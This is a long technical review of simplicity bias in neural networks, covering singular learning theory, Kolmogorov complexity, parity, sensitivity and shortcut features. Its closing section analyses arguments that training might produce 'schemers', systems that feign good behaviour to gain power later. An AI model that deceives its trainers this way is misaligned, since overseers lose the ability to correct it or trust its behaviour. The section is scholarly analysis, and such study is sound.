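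A simple argument supports the expected correlation. The earlier network with 1,001,000 weights copies a five-unit teacher by fixing 6,000 of them and leaving the rest free. The squared error grows at most quadratically as the fixed weights move away from their values, so λ is at most 3,000 at that setting, compared with 500,500 for a regular model of the same size. K is low too, because if each fixed weight takes eight bits, a program can compute the function from a list of 48,000 bits and instructions for running the network.

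Functions that need only a small part of a network are therefore simple by both measures. The converse does not hold, because a low λ can come from a peculiarity of the formula, as in the one-weight learner, and a function with a short program may still need a large network.

The discussion left one disagreement unresolved. Another commenter argued that Kolmogorov complexity has little bearing on how a network learns, which depends on the loss landscape. Skalse replied that any explanation of generalisation has to compare the network's inductive biases with the problems people expect to use it on, and that computational simplicity is a rough guide to what those problems are like. He acknowledged that this is an assumption about the world that mathematics can't prove.

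Both sides accepted that some popular accounts had overstated what singular learning theory explains about generalisation. They also agreed that the theory might help explain sudden changes during training. Skalse still thought studying the parameter-function map directly was the more promising way to understand generalisation.

### Turing machines with errors

The RLCT can also prefer the longer of two programs that compute the same function. Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, study this in Turing machines, a standard mathematical model of a computer. A table defines each machine by giving the symbol to write, the next state and the direction to move for every combination of internal state and tape symbol. A universal machine can simulate any other machine by reading that machine's table from a second tape.

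Programs are discrete, so λ is undefined for them until they are placed in a continuous space. Murfet and Troiani build such a space by letting the universal machine misread entries of the table. Each point in the space gives the probability of each misreading, and ordinary programs are the points where all these probabilities are zero. The loss depends on how often the simulated machine ends in the wrong state after a fixed number of steps.

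All the tables have the same size, so a program is short if it leaves most of its table unused. Misreading an unused entry doesn't affect the program's output, and these entries add nothing to λ. To this extent, λ agrees with description length.

The entries that a program does use can differ in cost, however. Near a correct program, the excess loss is comparable to the square of the probability of a wrong answer. Suppose the machine misreads one entry with probability ε:

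- If a single misreading spoils the answer, the probability of a wrong answer is proportional to ε and the excess loss to ε². The entry contributes 1/2 to λ.
- If the program runs its calculation three times and takes a majority vote, two runs have to go wrong. With one reading per run, the probability is about 3ε² and the excess loss is about 9ε⁴. The entry contributes only 1/4.

To keep this loss below 10^(−8), the first program can tolerate one misreading in 10,000, while the second can tolerate about one in 170.

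Suppose a program uses 100 two-valued entries, each of which affects the output independently, so λ = 50. A version with majority voting needs perhaps 20 more entries to organise the repetitions and the vote, and misreading any of those still makes the answer wrong. If an error in the original entries affects only the run in which it happens, λ for the longer program is at most 100/4 + 20/2 = 35. With enough data, a Bayesian learner would prefer the longer program, although it has 20% more entries and takes about three times as long to run. K is the same for both programs because they compute the same function.

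Murfet and Troiani show more generally that error correction removes low-order terms from the Taylor series of the loss, which puts an upper bound on λ. They also relate the curvature of the loss to a program's structure. For each table entry i and input x, let g_i(x) be the number of ways that a single misreading of entry i can make the answer to x wrong. Up to a constant factor, the curvature matrix for their polynomial version of the loss has the entries

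E[ g_i(x) · g_j(x) ]

averaged over inputs. If a program handles two kinds of input with separate parts of its table, this product is zero whenever i and j belong to different parts, and the matrix splits into two blocks. If two entries cause errors on the same inputs in fixed proportion, the matrix has a flat direction. Murfet and Troiani expect typical programs to have many flat directions.

The values depend on the universal machine, the way errors enter and the time limit. Murfet and Troiani also expect that smaller terms in the free-energy formula may matter when a learner infers programs, so they treat λ as a starting point. Their theorems are about Bayesian inference over Turing machines and do not show that SGD gives neural networks any preference for error correction.

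### A description length based on the RLCT

Urdshals and colleagues prove that λ determines the length of one kind of description. In their two-part code, a sender first transmits a model and then uses it to encode n examples. Exact weights would take infinitely many bits, so the sender and receiver agree on a finite list of models such that every possible model is close to one on the list. With a coarser list, the model takes fewer bits to send but the examples take more. The total is shortest when the list allows an excess loss of about 1/n per example.

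The code gives shorter names to models that occupy more of weight space. Compared with a code based on the true distribution, the total number of extra bits is, to leading order,

λ · log₂ n

For the ten-input linear network with a rank-two target, where λ = 42, this comes to about 560 bits at 10,000 examples. A regular model that also had 200 weights would need about 1,330 bits. The theorem assumes independent examples, a network that can represent the true distribution exactly, and probabilities that never fall below some positive minimum.

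The code measures simplicity by volume in weight space, so it depends on the architecture. A function with a short program gets a long codeword if its volume is tiny. The result therefore connects λ with description length under this code, but not with K.

### Compressing the Pythia models

People usually compress networks by simpler means, such as rounding every weight to a fixed set of evenly spaced values. Urdshals and colleagues argue informally that the number of bits per weight needed to keep the excess loss below ε should be about

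(λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

where d is the number of weights. They obtain this by requiring each cell of the rounding grid to have no more volume than the low-loss region. But a cell can satisfy this condition without fitting inside the region. Take two weights and an excess loss of w₁², so that the second weight has no effect and λ = 1/2. For ε = 0.0001, the formula allows cells 0.1 wide, although w₁ has to be within 0.01 of its best value. The formula is thus a plausible guide to how compressibility might vary, and no theorem guarantees it for ordinary rounding.

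To test this, Urdshals and colleagues compressed the Pythia models whose LLCs they had estimated, using checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000. They clipped the weights to a range and rounded them, choosing the range that gave the lowest loss. They then recorded the smallest number of values the weights could be rounded to while keeping the increase in loss to 0.5, which typically lowers the probability of the correct token by about 40%. The table gives the results for this method and five others.

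| Change to the model | How tolerance of the change relates to the estimated LLC |
|---|---|
| Rounding, with the best range | Number of values needed rises linearly over selected checkpoints |
| Rounding, with the range set by the largest weight | Number of values needed rises, but a straight line fits less well |
| Factorising weight matrices | Share of weights needed mostly rises, but levels off late in training for the largest model |
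| Adding noise in proportion to each weight | Tolerable noise mostly falls |
| Adding equally large noise to all weights | No simple pattern |
| Removing attention heads at random, then retraining | Curves too irregular to compare |

Factorisation keeps only the largest singular values of a weight matrix and replaces the matrix with a product of smaller ones. Urdshals and colleagues suspect that changes in the weights' magnitude during training obscure the relation for noise of equal size.

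The straight lines for the first method fit closely, with an R² of at least 0.98, but they cover only some of the checkpoints. It is also unclear which quantity is linear. The formula predicts a linear relation for the number of bits, but Urdshals and colleagues mostly describe one for the number of rounding values, which grows exponentially with the number of bits. Over a narrow range, both relations can look linear.

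A more serious problem is that the LLC estimate and the number of rounding values both rise during training. Urdshals and colleagues note that plotting compressibility against the training step gives similar curves. The correlation may therefore show only that both quantities increase as a model learns. Comparing models with the same loss and the same amount of training but different LLCs would be a stronger test.

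The experiment is a useful check on the LLC estimates, which could easily have been meaningless for models of this size. It provides little evidence that a low LLC leads to good generalisation, because the models became harder to compress during training.

### Do networks learn programs?

A bolder idea, common among researchers who study the internal workings of networks, is that training resembles a search for short programs that explain the data. These programs are calculations built from small reusable steps and encoded in the weights. On this view, deep learning is a practical counterpart to Solomonoff's ideal learner and has a bias that K describes at least approximately.

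The clearest evidence comes from modular addition. A small transformer receives two numbers between 0 and 112 and must return the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. For 100 and 50, the answer is 37. There are 12,769 pairs, and the network trains on about 30% of them. It soon fits all the training pairs, but its accuracy on the rest stays near chance until much later, when it jumps to nearly 100%. This delayed jump is called grokking.

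In 2023 Nanda and co-workers worked out what such a network had learned. It places the numbers around circles, so that adding two numbers becomes adding two angles, and it combines the angles with trigonometric identities. For numbers a and b, it scores each possible answer c using terms of the form

cos( 2πk(a + b − c) / 113 )

for a few values of k. At the right answer every cosine equals 1, while at a wrong one they partly cancel.

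The network can fit the training pairs by memorising them or by using this method, so empirical risk does not distinguish the two. A table of the training answers takes about 26,000 bits, whereas a program for the rule is very short, so a preference for low K would favour the method that generalises. But the change in this experiment is driven by weight decay, which penalises large weights rather than long programs. The result shows that a network can learn an algorithm, but not whether training generally favours short ones.

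Larger networks provide some similar examples, such as an image classifier in which a unit that responds to cars receives input from units that respond to wheels, windows and car bodies. Such clear cases are rare, and most of what happens inside large networks remains unexplained. Supporters answer that someone who measured individual transistors in a games console would also struggle to find the program it was running. That is a fair reason not to reject the hypothesis, but it also makes the hypothesis hard to test.

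One deeper difficulty is that programs are discrete and weights are continuous, so one program would have to turn into another somewhere along a smooth path between two networks, with no obvious place to draw the line. Murfet and Troiani may offer a way to deal with this, since their space of noisy programs is continuous and the geometry around each program reflects its structure, but nobody has a comparable account for ordinary neural networks. Another is that known general methods of searching for short programs take exponential time, and the hypothesis does not explain how gradient descent avoids this. Gradient descent does not always avoid it, since networks often fail to learn parity even though a very short program computes it.

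### Circuit size

K does not depend on how long a program takes to run, but a network has only a fixed number of layers to compute its answer. This suggests measuring simplicity by circuit size instead. A Boolean circuit combines input bits through AND, OR and NOT gates, and its size is the number of gates. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse conjectures that fully connected networks favour functions with small circuits, or something very close to that, but says this still needs checking.

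The conjecture has some support. One ReLU unit can act as an AND gate by computing a + b − 1 and replacing negative results with zero, and the other gates are just as easy to build. A function with a small circuit therefore needs only a small part of a large network, which limits both λ and K in the way described for the five-unit teacher. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that more probable functions tend to have shorter logical formulas. This also gives the conjecture some support, since a formula is a circuit that cannot reuse intermediate results.

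But parity is a problem for circuit size too. The parity of 100 bits takes about 400 gates, whereas nearly all functions of 100 bits need more than 10^28. Parity is therefore extremely simple by this measure, yet it is hard for networks to learn. A better measure would probably have to account for how abruptly the output changes with the input, or for whether gradient descent can learn the circuit one step at a time.

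Theorems connect λ with volume and with the two-part code, and small subnetworks guarantee that both λ and K are low. The link between the LLC and practical compression is a correlation measured in one family of models. It is still a conjecture that low λ generally means low K in trained networks, and any claim that SGD prefers low λ or low K is also a conjecture.

The seven-bit networks are small enough to test this conjecture. One could train many networks on the same 64 examples and record the Lempel-Ziv complexity of each learned function, the smallest circuit found for it, and the estimated LLC of the weights. Repeating this with several architectures would show whether the measures agree in general or only for certain parameter-function maps.

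## When a preference for simplicity does not give good generalisation

Even if networks favour functions that are simple by one of these measures, the preference helps only on targets that are simple by the same measure. No bias is good for every target, so simplicity bias can explain good generalisation only together with a claim about the data.

### Are real data simple?

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, supply that claim. The no-free-lunch theorems give every possible labelling equal weight, and nearly all labellings are incompressible. Goldblum and colleagues prove a version that makes this explicit. If the labels of n examples are random draws from C classes, then with high probability every classifier h has a cross-entropy of at least

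ln C − (ln 2 / n) · (K(h) + smaller terms)

With 50,000 examples in ten classes, a classifier that takes 10,000 bits to describe can lower the loss only from 2.30, the value for guessing, to about 2.16.

Real labels, by contrast, can often be compressed. Goldblum and colleagues used a compressed network's predictions to encode the labels of CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and most of their tabular datasets in far fewer bits than a plain list would take, even counting the bits of the network itself. Tabular data consist of rows of separate quantities, such as records of flight delays.

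They also argue that networks prefer simple functions even on kinds of data they were not designed for. They arranged the columns of tabular datasets as the pixels of an image and trained convolutional networks on the result. Neighbouring pixels had no special relation, yet the networks generalised well, and a compression bound came close to their test error. They also tested GPT-3 on number sequences generated by short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of its shortest formula. GPT-3 could have learned this preference from its training text, but GPT-2 models with random weights also favoured simple sequences, which here meant ones that repeat a short pattern.

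This is good evidence of a broad match between networks and the data people give them. But the method uses networks to compress the labels, so it can show that labels are simple only if a network can learn them. Goldblum and colleagues note that transformers do a limited amount of computation per input and so cannot implement many short algorithms that would generalise well.

### Why gradient descent struggles with parity

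Suppose the target is the parity of a hidden subset of the d input bits, so the label is +1 if the subset contains an even number of 1s and −1 otherwise. With d = 30, naming the subset takes 30 bits, while a table of the labels for every input has about a billion entries. By the zero-error bound for finite classes, about 240 examples are enough to guarantee an error below 10%, and a computer can find a subset that fits them almost instantly by solving linear equations modulo 2.

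Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained ReLU networks on this problem with 10d hidden units, more than enough to express every such parity. Learning slowed as the number of bits, d, grew, and at around d = 30 the networks did no better than guessing after any reasonable training time.

The gradient hardly depends on which subset is the target. Write h for the target and g_j(x) for the rate at which the network's output on x changes with weight θ_j. With half the squared error, the gradient for that weight is

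E[f_θ(x) · g_j(x)] − E[h(x) · g_j(x)]

Only the second term involves the target, and it measures the correlation between h and g_j. If the inputs are uniformly random, any two different parities are uncorrelated. Their product is the parity of the bits that belong to exactly one of the two subsets, and this is +1 and −1 equally often. The 2^d parities therefore behave like perpendicular axes of length 1. By Pythagoras, the squared correlations of g_j with all of them add up to at most E[g_j²], so their average is at most E[g_j²]/2^d. Summing over the weights, with G² for the sum of all the E[g_j²], gives

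average squared size of the part that depends on the target ≤ G²/2^d

For d = 30, the typical signal is thus at most about G/33,000. The average over a batch of B examples has a random error of about G/√B, so detecting the signal in one step would take about a billion examples. The proof holds for any architecture, so a deeper or wider network does not help unless G becomes enormous. If the learner knows that the subset has only three bits, there are 4,060 candidates instead of a billion and the limit on the signal rises to about G/64, which does not rule out networks learning parities of small subsets.

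The difficulty comes from not knowing the subset. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a suitable recurrent network, which reads its input one symbol at a time, can learn the parity of all the bits. The argument also concerns gradients averaged over many examples, whereas *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that SGD with small enough batches can learn parities in polynomial time from carefully constructed initial weights, even though they contain no information about the target. Ordinary training does not start from such weights, so learning parities remains difficult in practice, though not impossible. A prediction based on Kolmogorov complexity alone is therefore wrong for networks in practice.

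### Sensitivity

Sensitivity accounts for parity better. The sensitivity of a Boolean function at an input is the number of bits that would change the output if flipped individually, and its average sensitivity is the mean over all inputs. On three bits, the function that copies the first bit has an average sensitivity of 1, the majority function 1.5, and parity 3. On n bits, the values are 1, roughly √n, and n. A function whose outputs are chosen by coin tosses averages n/2, half the value for parity. This may be why Mingard and colleagues' networks could do worse than chance on parity, since a learner biased towards giving the same label to inputs that differ in one bit will be systematically wrong.

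*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) compared transformers with LSTMs, a common kind of recurrent network. When both had fitted all their training data, the transformers had learned functions with lower sensitivity than the LSTMs had.

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace this preference to the shape of the loss. A transformer's attention layers take weighted averages over the input, so without layer normalisation, flipping one of n bits changes the output at other positions by only about 1/n. Parity needs every bit to be decisive. Layer normalisation can amplify the tiny differences, but a slight change in the weights ruins the amplification. For outputs of +1 and −1, Hahn and Rofin prove that on long enough inputs even a tiny random change to the weights alters the output by a mean squared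 amount of at least

(average sensitivity)/n − (a term that shrinks exponentially with width)

For parity this is close to 1, the same as if the altered network output 0 for every input, and for majority it tends to zero. In experiments with 4 to 30 bits, the solutions for parity became steadily sharper as the inputs got longer, while those for majority and the first bit were orders of magnitude flatter and changed little.

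The problem largely disappears if the transformer outputs intermediate results, starting with the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on. Each result then depends only on the previous result and one new bit. Hahn and Rofin found low sharpness with this method even at about 300 bits. The final function and its Kolmogorov complexity are unchanged.

Their theorem concerns the limit of long inputs and the loss around a solution, not the course of training. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) shows the danger of reading too much into such limits. It counts the inputs at which a function has zero sensitivity, and proves that functions with very few such inputs occupy zero volume in a transformer's weight space. Parity has none, so it occupies zero volume. But the function that copies the first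 bit has none either, because flipping that bit always changes the answer, and Hahn and Rofin report that transformers learn such functions well. Their finding is compatible with the zero-volume theorem because the theorem requires a single setting of the weights to work, with a fixed margin, at every input length.

A bias towards low-sensitivity functions can also hurt generalisation when the training inputs are noisy. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on strings with some bits flipped at random, but with labels from the clean strings, and tested them on clean strings. The transformers could learn parities of a few bits and majorities of an odd number of bits. On random functions of a few bits they typically failed, even though their predictions on noisy strings were nearly optimal.

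For example, suppose the label is 1 only when three particular bits are all 1, and noise flips each bit with probability 0.25. A learner that sees three 1s can be only 42% sure (0.75³) that the clean bits were all 1, so it does best by always answering 0. On clean strings, this is wrong one time in eight. When the label is a parity, the parity of the noisy bits remains the best guess at any noise rate below one half. Peters and colleagues attribute the failures to this effect and the transformers' bias. In the three-bit example, the noisy data alone cause the failure, since a learner with unlimited noisy data and no bias would also answer 0. The bias matters when the target and a less sensitive function predict the noisy labels about equally well.

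### Simple features that crowd out better ones

Parity is an artificial target, but networks also ignore complex rules they can learn. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah and co-workers built datasets in which each input coordinate was a separate feature. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of thresholds a classifier needs to separate the two classes. A linear feature needs one, because the positive examples lie above zero and the negative ones below. A five-slab feature needs four, because the classes alternate over five intervals.

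One dataset had a linear feature and 49 five-slab features, each of which was enough to predict the label perfectly. To see which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values between examples, which breaks its link to the label. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the network's ranking score from a perfect 1.0 to 0.5, the level of guessing. Shuffling all the slab features together had no effect. The result was the same with 249 complex features.

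They found the same pattern in images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, pairing 0 with a car and 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, though one of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs to classify. A network that ignores the photograph fails when the digits and vehicles are no longer paired this way, but its training and test accuracy would not reveal this.

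The preference can also lower accuracy on new data from the same distribution. In another dataset, the linear feature was uninformative for 10% of examples, which limited its accuracy to 95%, while each seven-slab feature still predicted every label correctly. Fully connected networks reached test accuracies of only 94.0% to 94.9%, even after a search over learning rates, batch sizes, momentum and weight decay. Their training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so they had apparently memorised most of the exceptions to the linear rule instead of using a slab feature. Without the linear feature, the same networks learned the slabs and reached 100% test accuracy.

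These datasets exaggerate the contrast between features, and later work has looked for the effect in less contrived settings. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) object that such experiments depend on hand-made features, and give a general definition of the bias for networks with one hidden layer. According to *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022), the bias can do harm even when the data are balanced and offer no obvious shortcut, because some groups of examples are more complex for the model than others.

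### How the amount of data changes the choice

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose a rule for when a network will give up a simple feature for a complex one. They treat training as a search for the shortest two-part code. For a predictor p and N training examples, the expected length is

L(p) + N · (average bits per label under p)

L(p) is the cost of describing the predictor, which is paid once, while the cost of the labels grows with N. With little data the cheapest predictor wins even if it is inaccurate. A more complex one takes over when N exceeds

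(extra bits to describe the complex predictor) / (bits it saves per label)

The experiment tested this on coloured handwritten digits, where the task was to say whether the digit was at least 5. In one setting, the colour agreed with the right answer in 75% of images, while the shape always determined it. Encoding each label takes about 0.81 bits with a rule based on colour and none with a perfect reading of the shape. If the shape rule took 1,000 more bits to describe than the colour rule, the switch from colour to shape would come at about 1,230 examples, when the bits saved on labels would outweigh the longer description. More data would then make the network more reliable, because colour is more likely than shape to change outside the training set.

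In the other setting, more data had the opposite effect. The label disagreed with the digit's shape in 15% of images, so the shape rule leaves about 0.61 bits per label to encode. Colour determined the label exactly, but the mapping was reversed in half of the images, and only a small watermark showed which mapping applied. The watermark came from two sets of up to 100 arbitrary patterns, one set for each mapping. A network that memorises the patterns can predict every label, but fails if the watermarks change. If the rule combining colour and watermark took 5,000 more bits to describe than the shape rule, a network would rely on shape up to about 8,200 examples and then switch to colour and watermark. Limiting the data can therefore protect against a complex, unreliable feature.

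To estimate L(p), Marty and colleagues trained networks on data in which only one feature was informative and added up the excess loss on each new block of examples, much as in the prequential regret described earlier. By this measure, a feature is simple if a network needs few examples to learn it. They then trained new networks on the full data with different values of N and recorded how much accuracy fell when they shuffled each feature. The observed switching point was the value of N at which shuffling one feature began to reduce accuracy more than shuffling the other.

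Across different levels of noise and numbers of watermarks, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The networks switched to shape earlier when the colours were noisier, and switched away from it later when there were more watermarks. The theory predicts a sudden switch, but the networks switched gradually, probably because a real network can use both features at once.

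Both sides of this comparison come from learning curves, so the experiment does not derive the networks' preferences from anything more basic. But the theory uses estimates from features learned one at a time to predict the outcome when features compete, and that prediction could easily have been wrong.

The rule may also explain why Shah and co-workers' networks did not use the perfect slabs. The noisy linear feature leaves one label in ten undetermined, so switching to a slab saves only about 0.1 bits per example. If learning a slab takes M bits, the total saving reaches M only after about 10·M examples. A training set can therefore be large enough for a network to learn the slabs when they are the only predictive feature, but several times too small for it to use them instead of the linear feature.

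### Tasks that suit another bias

The activation function strongly affects how complex a function a network tends to learn, so one can search for the activation function that suits each task. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) represented the activation function by about 50 adjustable points joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a network from new random weights, and an outer loop adjusted the points to improve the trained network's results on held-out data.

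| Task | Result of replacing ReLU with a learned function |
|---|---|
| Classifying small images | Almost no gain |
| Predicting the class number of the same images as a quantity | Clear gain, with more complex functions more accurate |
| 16 tabular datasets | Closed the gap to decision trees, which usually beat ReLU networks |
| Images that join a digit and a photograph | Could shift the network's reliance towards the photograph |
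| 22 algorithmic tasks, such as modular addition | Average accuracy of 61.5% with one shared function, against 19.9% |

On image classification, a search for an activation function that started from ReLU ended at a slightly smoothed version of it, close to a function that practitioners already use. This is what one would expect if researchers kept the components that suited their data. Similar pictures usually have the same label, but a function fitted to tabular data often has to change abruptly, since one day of the week can differ sharply from the next. The best level of complexity also varied between the tabular datasets, and ReLU networks did well on some of them.

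These results can be consistent with those of Goldblum and colleagues, whose convolutional networks generalised well on tabular data because of their simplicity bias. A bias can be good enough to guarantee much better performance than guessing and still generalise less well than a different bias. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) similarly reports that the role of the bias varies with the kind of image classification task.

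The experiments used small fully connected networks, which differed in more than complexity. On one dataset of house-number photographs, networks with ReLU and networks with learned activation functions had different accuracies at the same measured complexity. The learned functions also did not remove the preference for simple features. On the joined images, networks that trained for long enough came to rely mainly on the digit again.

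### What a measure of simplicity has to specify

If "simple" means whatever networks tend to learn, it is trivially true that they prefer simple functions, and the preference explains nothing. A useful measure of simplicity has to predict which function a network will learn before anyone trains it on the task. The measure has to take the architecture into account, because architectures differ in what they learn easily. Hahn and Rofin note, for example, that recurrent networks easily learn parity and apply it correctly to longer strings, which transformers fail to do.

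It also has to refer to the distribution of the inputs. The proof that gradients carry little information about parity assumes that each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Suppose instead that each bit is 1 with probability 0.9 and that the label is the parity of three of them. If bits and labels are written as +1 and −1, each of those three bits has a covariance of 0.23 with the label, while every other bit has a covariance of zero. A learner can then find the three bits by looking at one bit at a time, even though the target function and the length of its shortest program are unchanged.

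The feature a learner prefers can change as the training set grows. In Marty and colleagues' second setting, the learner prefers the more reliable feature only at intermediate training set sizes. The amount of computation needed for learning also matters, separately from the number of examples. A hidden parity can be learned from few examples, but a learner that uses gradients needs a great deal of computation to find it. Its prequential description is therefore long for a network trained by SGD and short for a program that solves equations.

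Prequential description length takes all four into account, as long as the training procedure is fixed. Measuring it takes a lot of compute because every point on the learning curve requires training a network from scratch, so Marty and colleagues kept to networks with two hidden layers and images of 32 by 32 pixels. Someone must also separate the features in advance, which is much harder for ordinary photographs or text than for a digit and its colour.

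## What simplicity arguments can say about the aims of trained models

Marty and colleagues could tell whether a network relied on colour or on shape by shuffling each feature in turn. Writers on AI safety face the harder problem of predicting what an advanced AI system would aim at in situations that training did not cover. If several aims would produce the same behaviour in training, the training data do not determine which one the system acquires, so a forecast has to rest on a theory of inductive bias.

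Carlsmith (2023) and Hubinger (2022) worry most about a system that behaves well in training because good behaviour will help it gain power later. Carlsmith calls this a schemer in *Scheming AIs*, and Hubinger calls it deceptively aligned in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* Such a system would need to understand that it is in training and have an aim that reaches beyond the current task. Its behaviour in training would look the same as that of a system with the intended aim.

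### The counting argument

Suppose that developers reward a system for collecting gold coins. Carlsmith describes four kinds of system that would do well:

- one that values collecting gold coins in the current task
- one that values something else that closely tracks gold coins during training
- one that values the reward itself
- a schemer, which could value almost anything in the long run, such as paperclips, staples or happiness

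The other three kinds of model need fairly specific aims, whereas a huge range of aims could motivate a schemer. According to the "strict" counting argument, SGD will probably select a schemer because there are more possible schemers than non-schemers.

Carlsmith doubts this step because it assumes that SGD is equally likely to pick any individual model that does well. Even if there were 2^100 schemers for every non-schemer, 100 steps of gradient descent could overcome the difference if each step halved the set of candidates, and a large training run may take more than a million steps. This works only if training favours non-schemers, for example because they perform slightly better.

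A "hazy" version of the argument does persuade Carlsmith. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can say why training would avoid it. Carlsmith calls this argument unprincipled and informal, but it is part of the reason for his estimate of about a 25% chance that scheming would partly explain a system's good performance. The estimate applies to a goal-directed, somewhat better than human system that understands its situation and was trained by current methods on varied, long tasks. Both versions of the argument assume that feigning good behaviour would serve the system's long-term aims.

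### The simplicity argument

Hubinger turns the count into a claim about description length. As a simplification, suppose that a model consists of a picture of the world, a procedure for making plans, and an objective. Models that do well on sufficiently varied tasks need much the same picture and procedure, so their description lengths differ mainly because of their objectives. A model with the intended objective must contain either a full specification of it or a pointer to the right part of its picture of the world. A schemer needs only the simplest long-term objective, because it can work out what its trainers want while it is running.

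Hubinger also considers that the outcome may depend on the path training takes. Early in training, a network would pick up rough aims that only approximate the intended one. Once it understood the training process, a small change that made those aims long-term would immediately improve its performance, because it would then behave well in order to achieve them. Correcting the aims would take many more steps.

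He cautions that researchers understand inductive biases poorly, and that simplicity and speed are only the two he feels able to analyse. Speed counts against schemers because they have to reason their way from their own objective to good behaviour. Hubinger discounts this argument because, in an experiment with translation models, the smallest networks that fitted the training data had the worst test loss. But that experiment is weak evidence about speed, because it varied network size, which changes the number of weights as well as the amount of computation.

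He also does not know how large the bias towards schemers is. A bias of 10 bits might be easy to correct, while one of 10,000 bits could require a fundamentally different way of training. He expects less danger from training a model only to predict text, because that objective is simple.

Carlsmith thinks a schemer's simplicity advantage is probably tiny. A schemer also needs concepts such as honesty and reward, so it can save only on the weights used to point to one concept rather than another. If a model has 2^50 concepts, an efficient code needs at most about 50 bits on average to name one. At one weight per bit, the schemer saves about 50 weights, or one part in 20 billion of a model with a trillion weights. Carlsmith offers this only as a rough guide.

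The simplicity argument also leads to an odd prediction. If training strongly favoured the simplest long-term aim, and maximising hydrogen happened to be the simplest, a system trained to collect gold coins might end up with that aim even if hydrogen played no part in its training. Carlsmith is sceptical of such predictions.

### The same count predicts overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would show that neural networks always overfit. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs. More functions therefore overfit than generalise, so by this reasoning SGD should select one that overfits.

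Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit the training set. This is the same kind of count as in the seven-bit example, on a much larger scale. The network generalised, but if SGD had sampled uniformly from these functions, the chance of getting more than half of the other problems right would have been about 1 in 10^185,000,000.

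Networks can represent the bad functions, so denying this does not answer the objection. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which "poisoned" networks had near-perfect training accuracy but less than 53% test accuracy on a two-class task, where ordinary SGD reached 98.5%.

They blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no known reason to favour one. They think the hazy argument relies on it too, since people once had the same vague reasons to expect overfitting. They estimate a probability of perhaps 0.1% or less that scheming will arise spontaneously in future AI systems. Carlsmith's 25% is not directly comparable, because it applies only to systems that already have aims and understand their situation.

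### Counting descriptions instead of functions

In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, Hubinger and others replied that the count should be over settings of the weights, or over programs of a given length, rather than over functions. Simple functions correspond to more of these settings or programs, so counting this way predicts that networks generalise.

The addition example shows why. Consider all programs of 20,000 bits, and suppose a program for addition needs 1,000 of them. The other 19,000 bits can take any values, so at least 2^19,000 programs add correctly. A program that stores the training answers in a table needs at least 14,200 bits for the table. That leaves at most 5,800 bits free, so there are at most 2^5,800 such programs, however they behave on other problems. Programs that add therefore outnumber those with a table by at least 2^13,200 to 1.

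This reply refutes the overfitting parody. It also works against a second parody, in which Belrose and Pope suggest that a network could be simpler if it returned a constant on all new inputs. Such a network would still have to store the training answers.

It does not establish that schemers are more likely, however. One commenter describes a schemer as a program that reads its goal from whatever bits happen to be in memory. The content of the goal then costs nothing, but the instructions for acting on it do. Suppose that the intended aim takes k bits to specify, that a schemer's extra instructions take s bits, and that scheming raises the loss by an average of c bits on each of N training examples. A learner that halves a model's probability for each extra bit of description would then give

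log₂(odds of a schemer) ≈ k − s − c·N

With k = 50 and no extra loss or instructions, the odds are about 10^15 to 1 in favour of the schemer. Carlsmith considers 50 weights negligible, which is right if simplicity matters only because it frees capacity for other uses, the reason he finds most convincing. If simplicity determines the prior probability, however, the 50 weights are decisive. Even then, 50 bits of extra instructions would cancel the advantage, as would an extra loss of only 0.00005 bits per example over a million examples.

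Hubinger assumes that c is zero, since schemers do everything they can to perform well. He also assumes that s is small, because a schemer's reasoning happens while the model runs and need not be stored in its weights. Carlsmith replies that this reasoning may need weights of its own. A schemer also has to check whether it can safely stop pretending, without falling for its developers' traps. Carlsmith guesses that these costs substantially outweigh the benefits of a simpler aim. Neither measures k, s or c.

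Another commenter asks what counting the possible aims adds once each has its own probability. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, nearly all possible guesses about its bias are wrong, but one can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. Likewise, one can't infer a model's likely aims from the number of possible aims without knowing how probable each one is.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates the same problem with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The chance is 1/3 if one picks the chord's endpoints uniformly on the circle, 1/2 if one picks its midpoint uniformly along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint uniformly inside the circle. All three methods are uniform, so "random" has no definite meaning until one chooses among them.

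A commenter on the post objects that friendly aims would occupy a tiny share of almost any space one might choose. The reply is that few of the possible DNA sequences for an animal as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. The post's author still accepts that counting provides some evidence, but thinks it should carry less weight the more the count differs from how developers train these systems.

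For a given network, the training procedure and the distribution of the initial weights are known, so the ambiguity in Bertrand's paradox need not arise. But nobody knows how to translate a distribution over weights into a distribution over aims.

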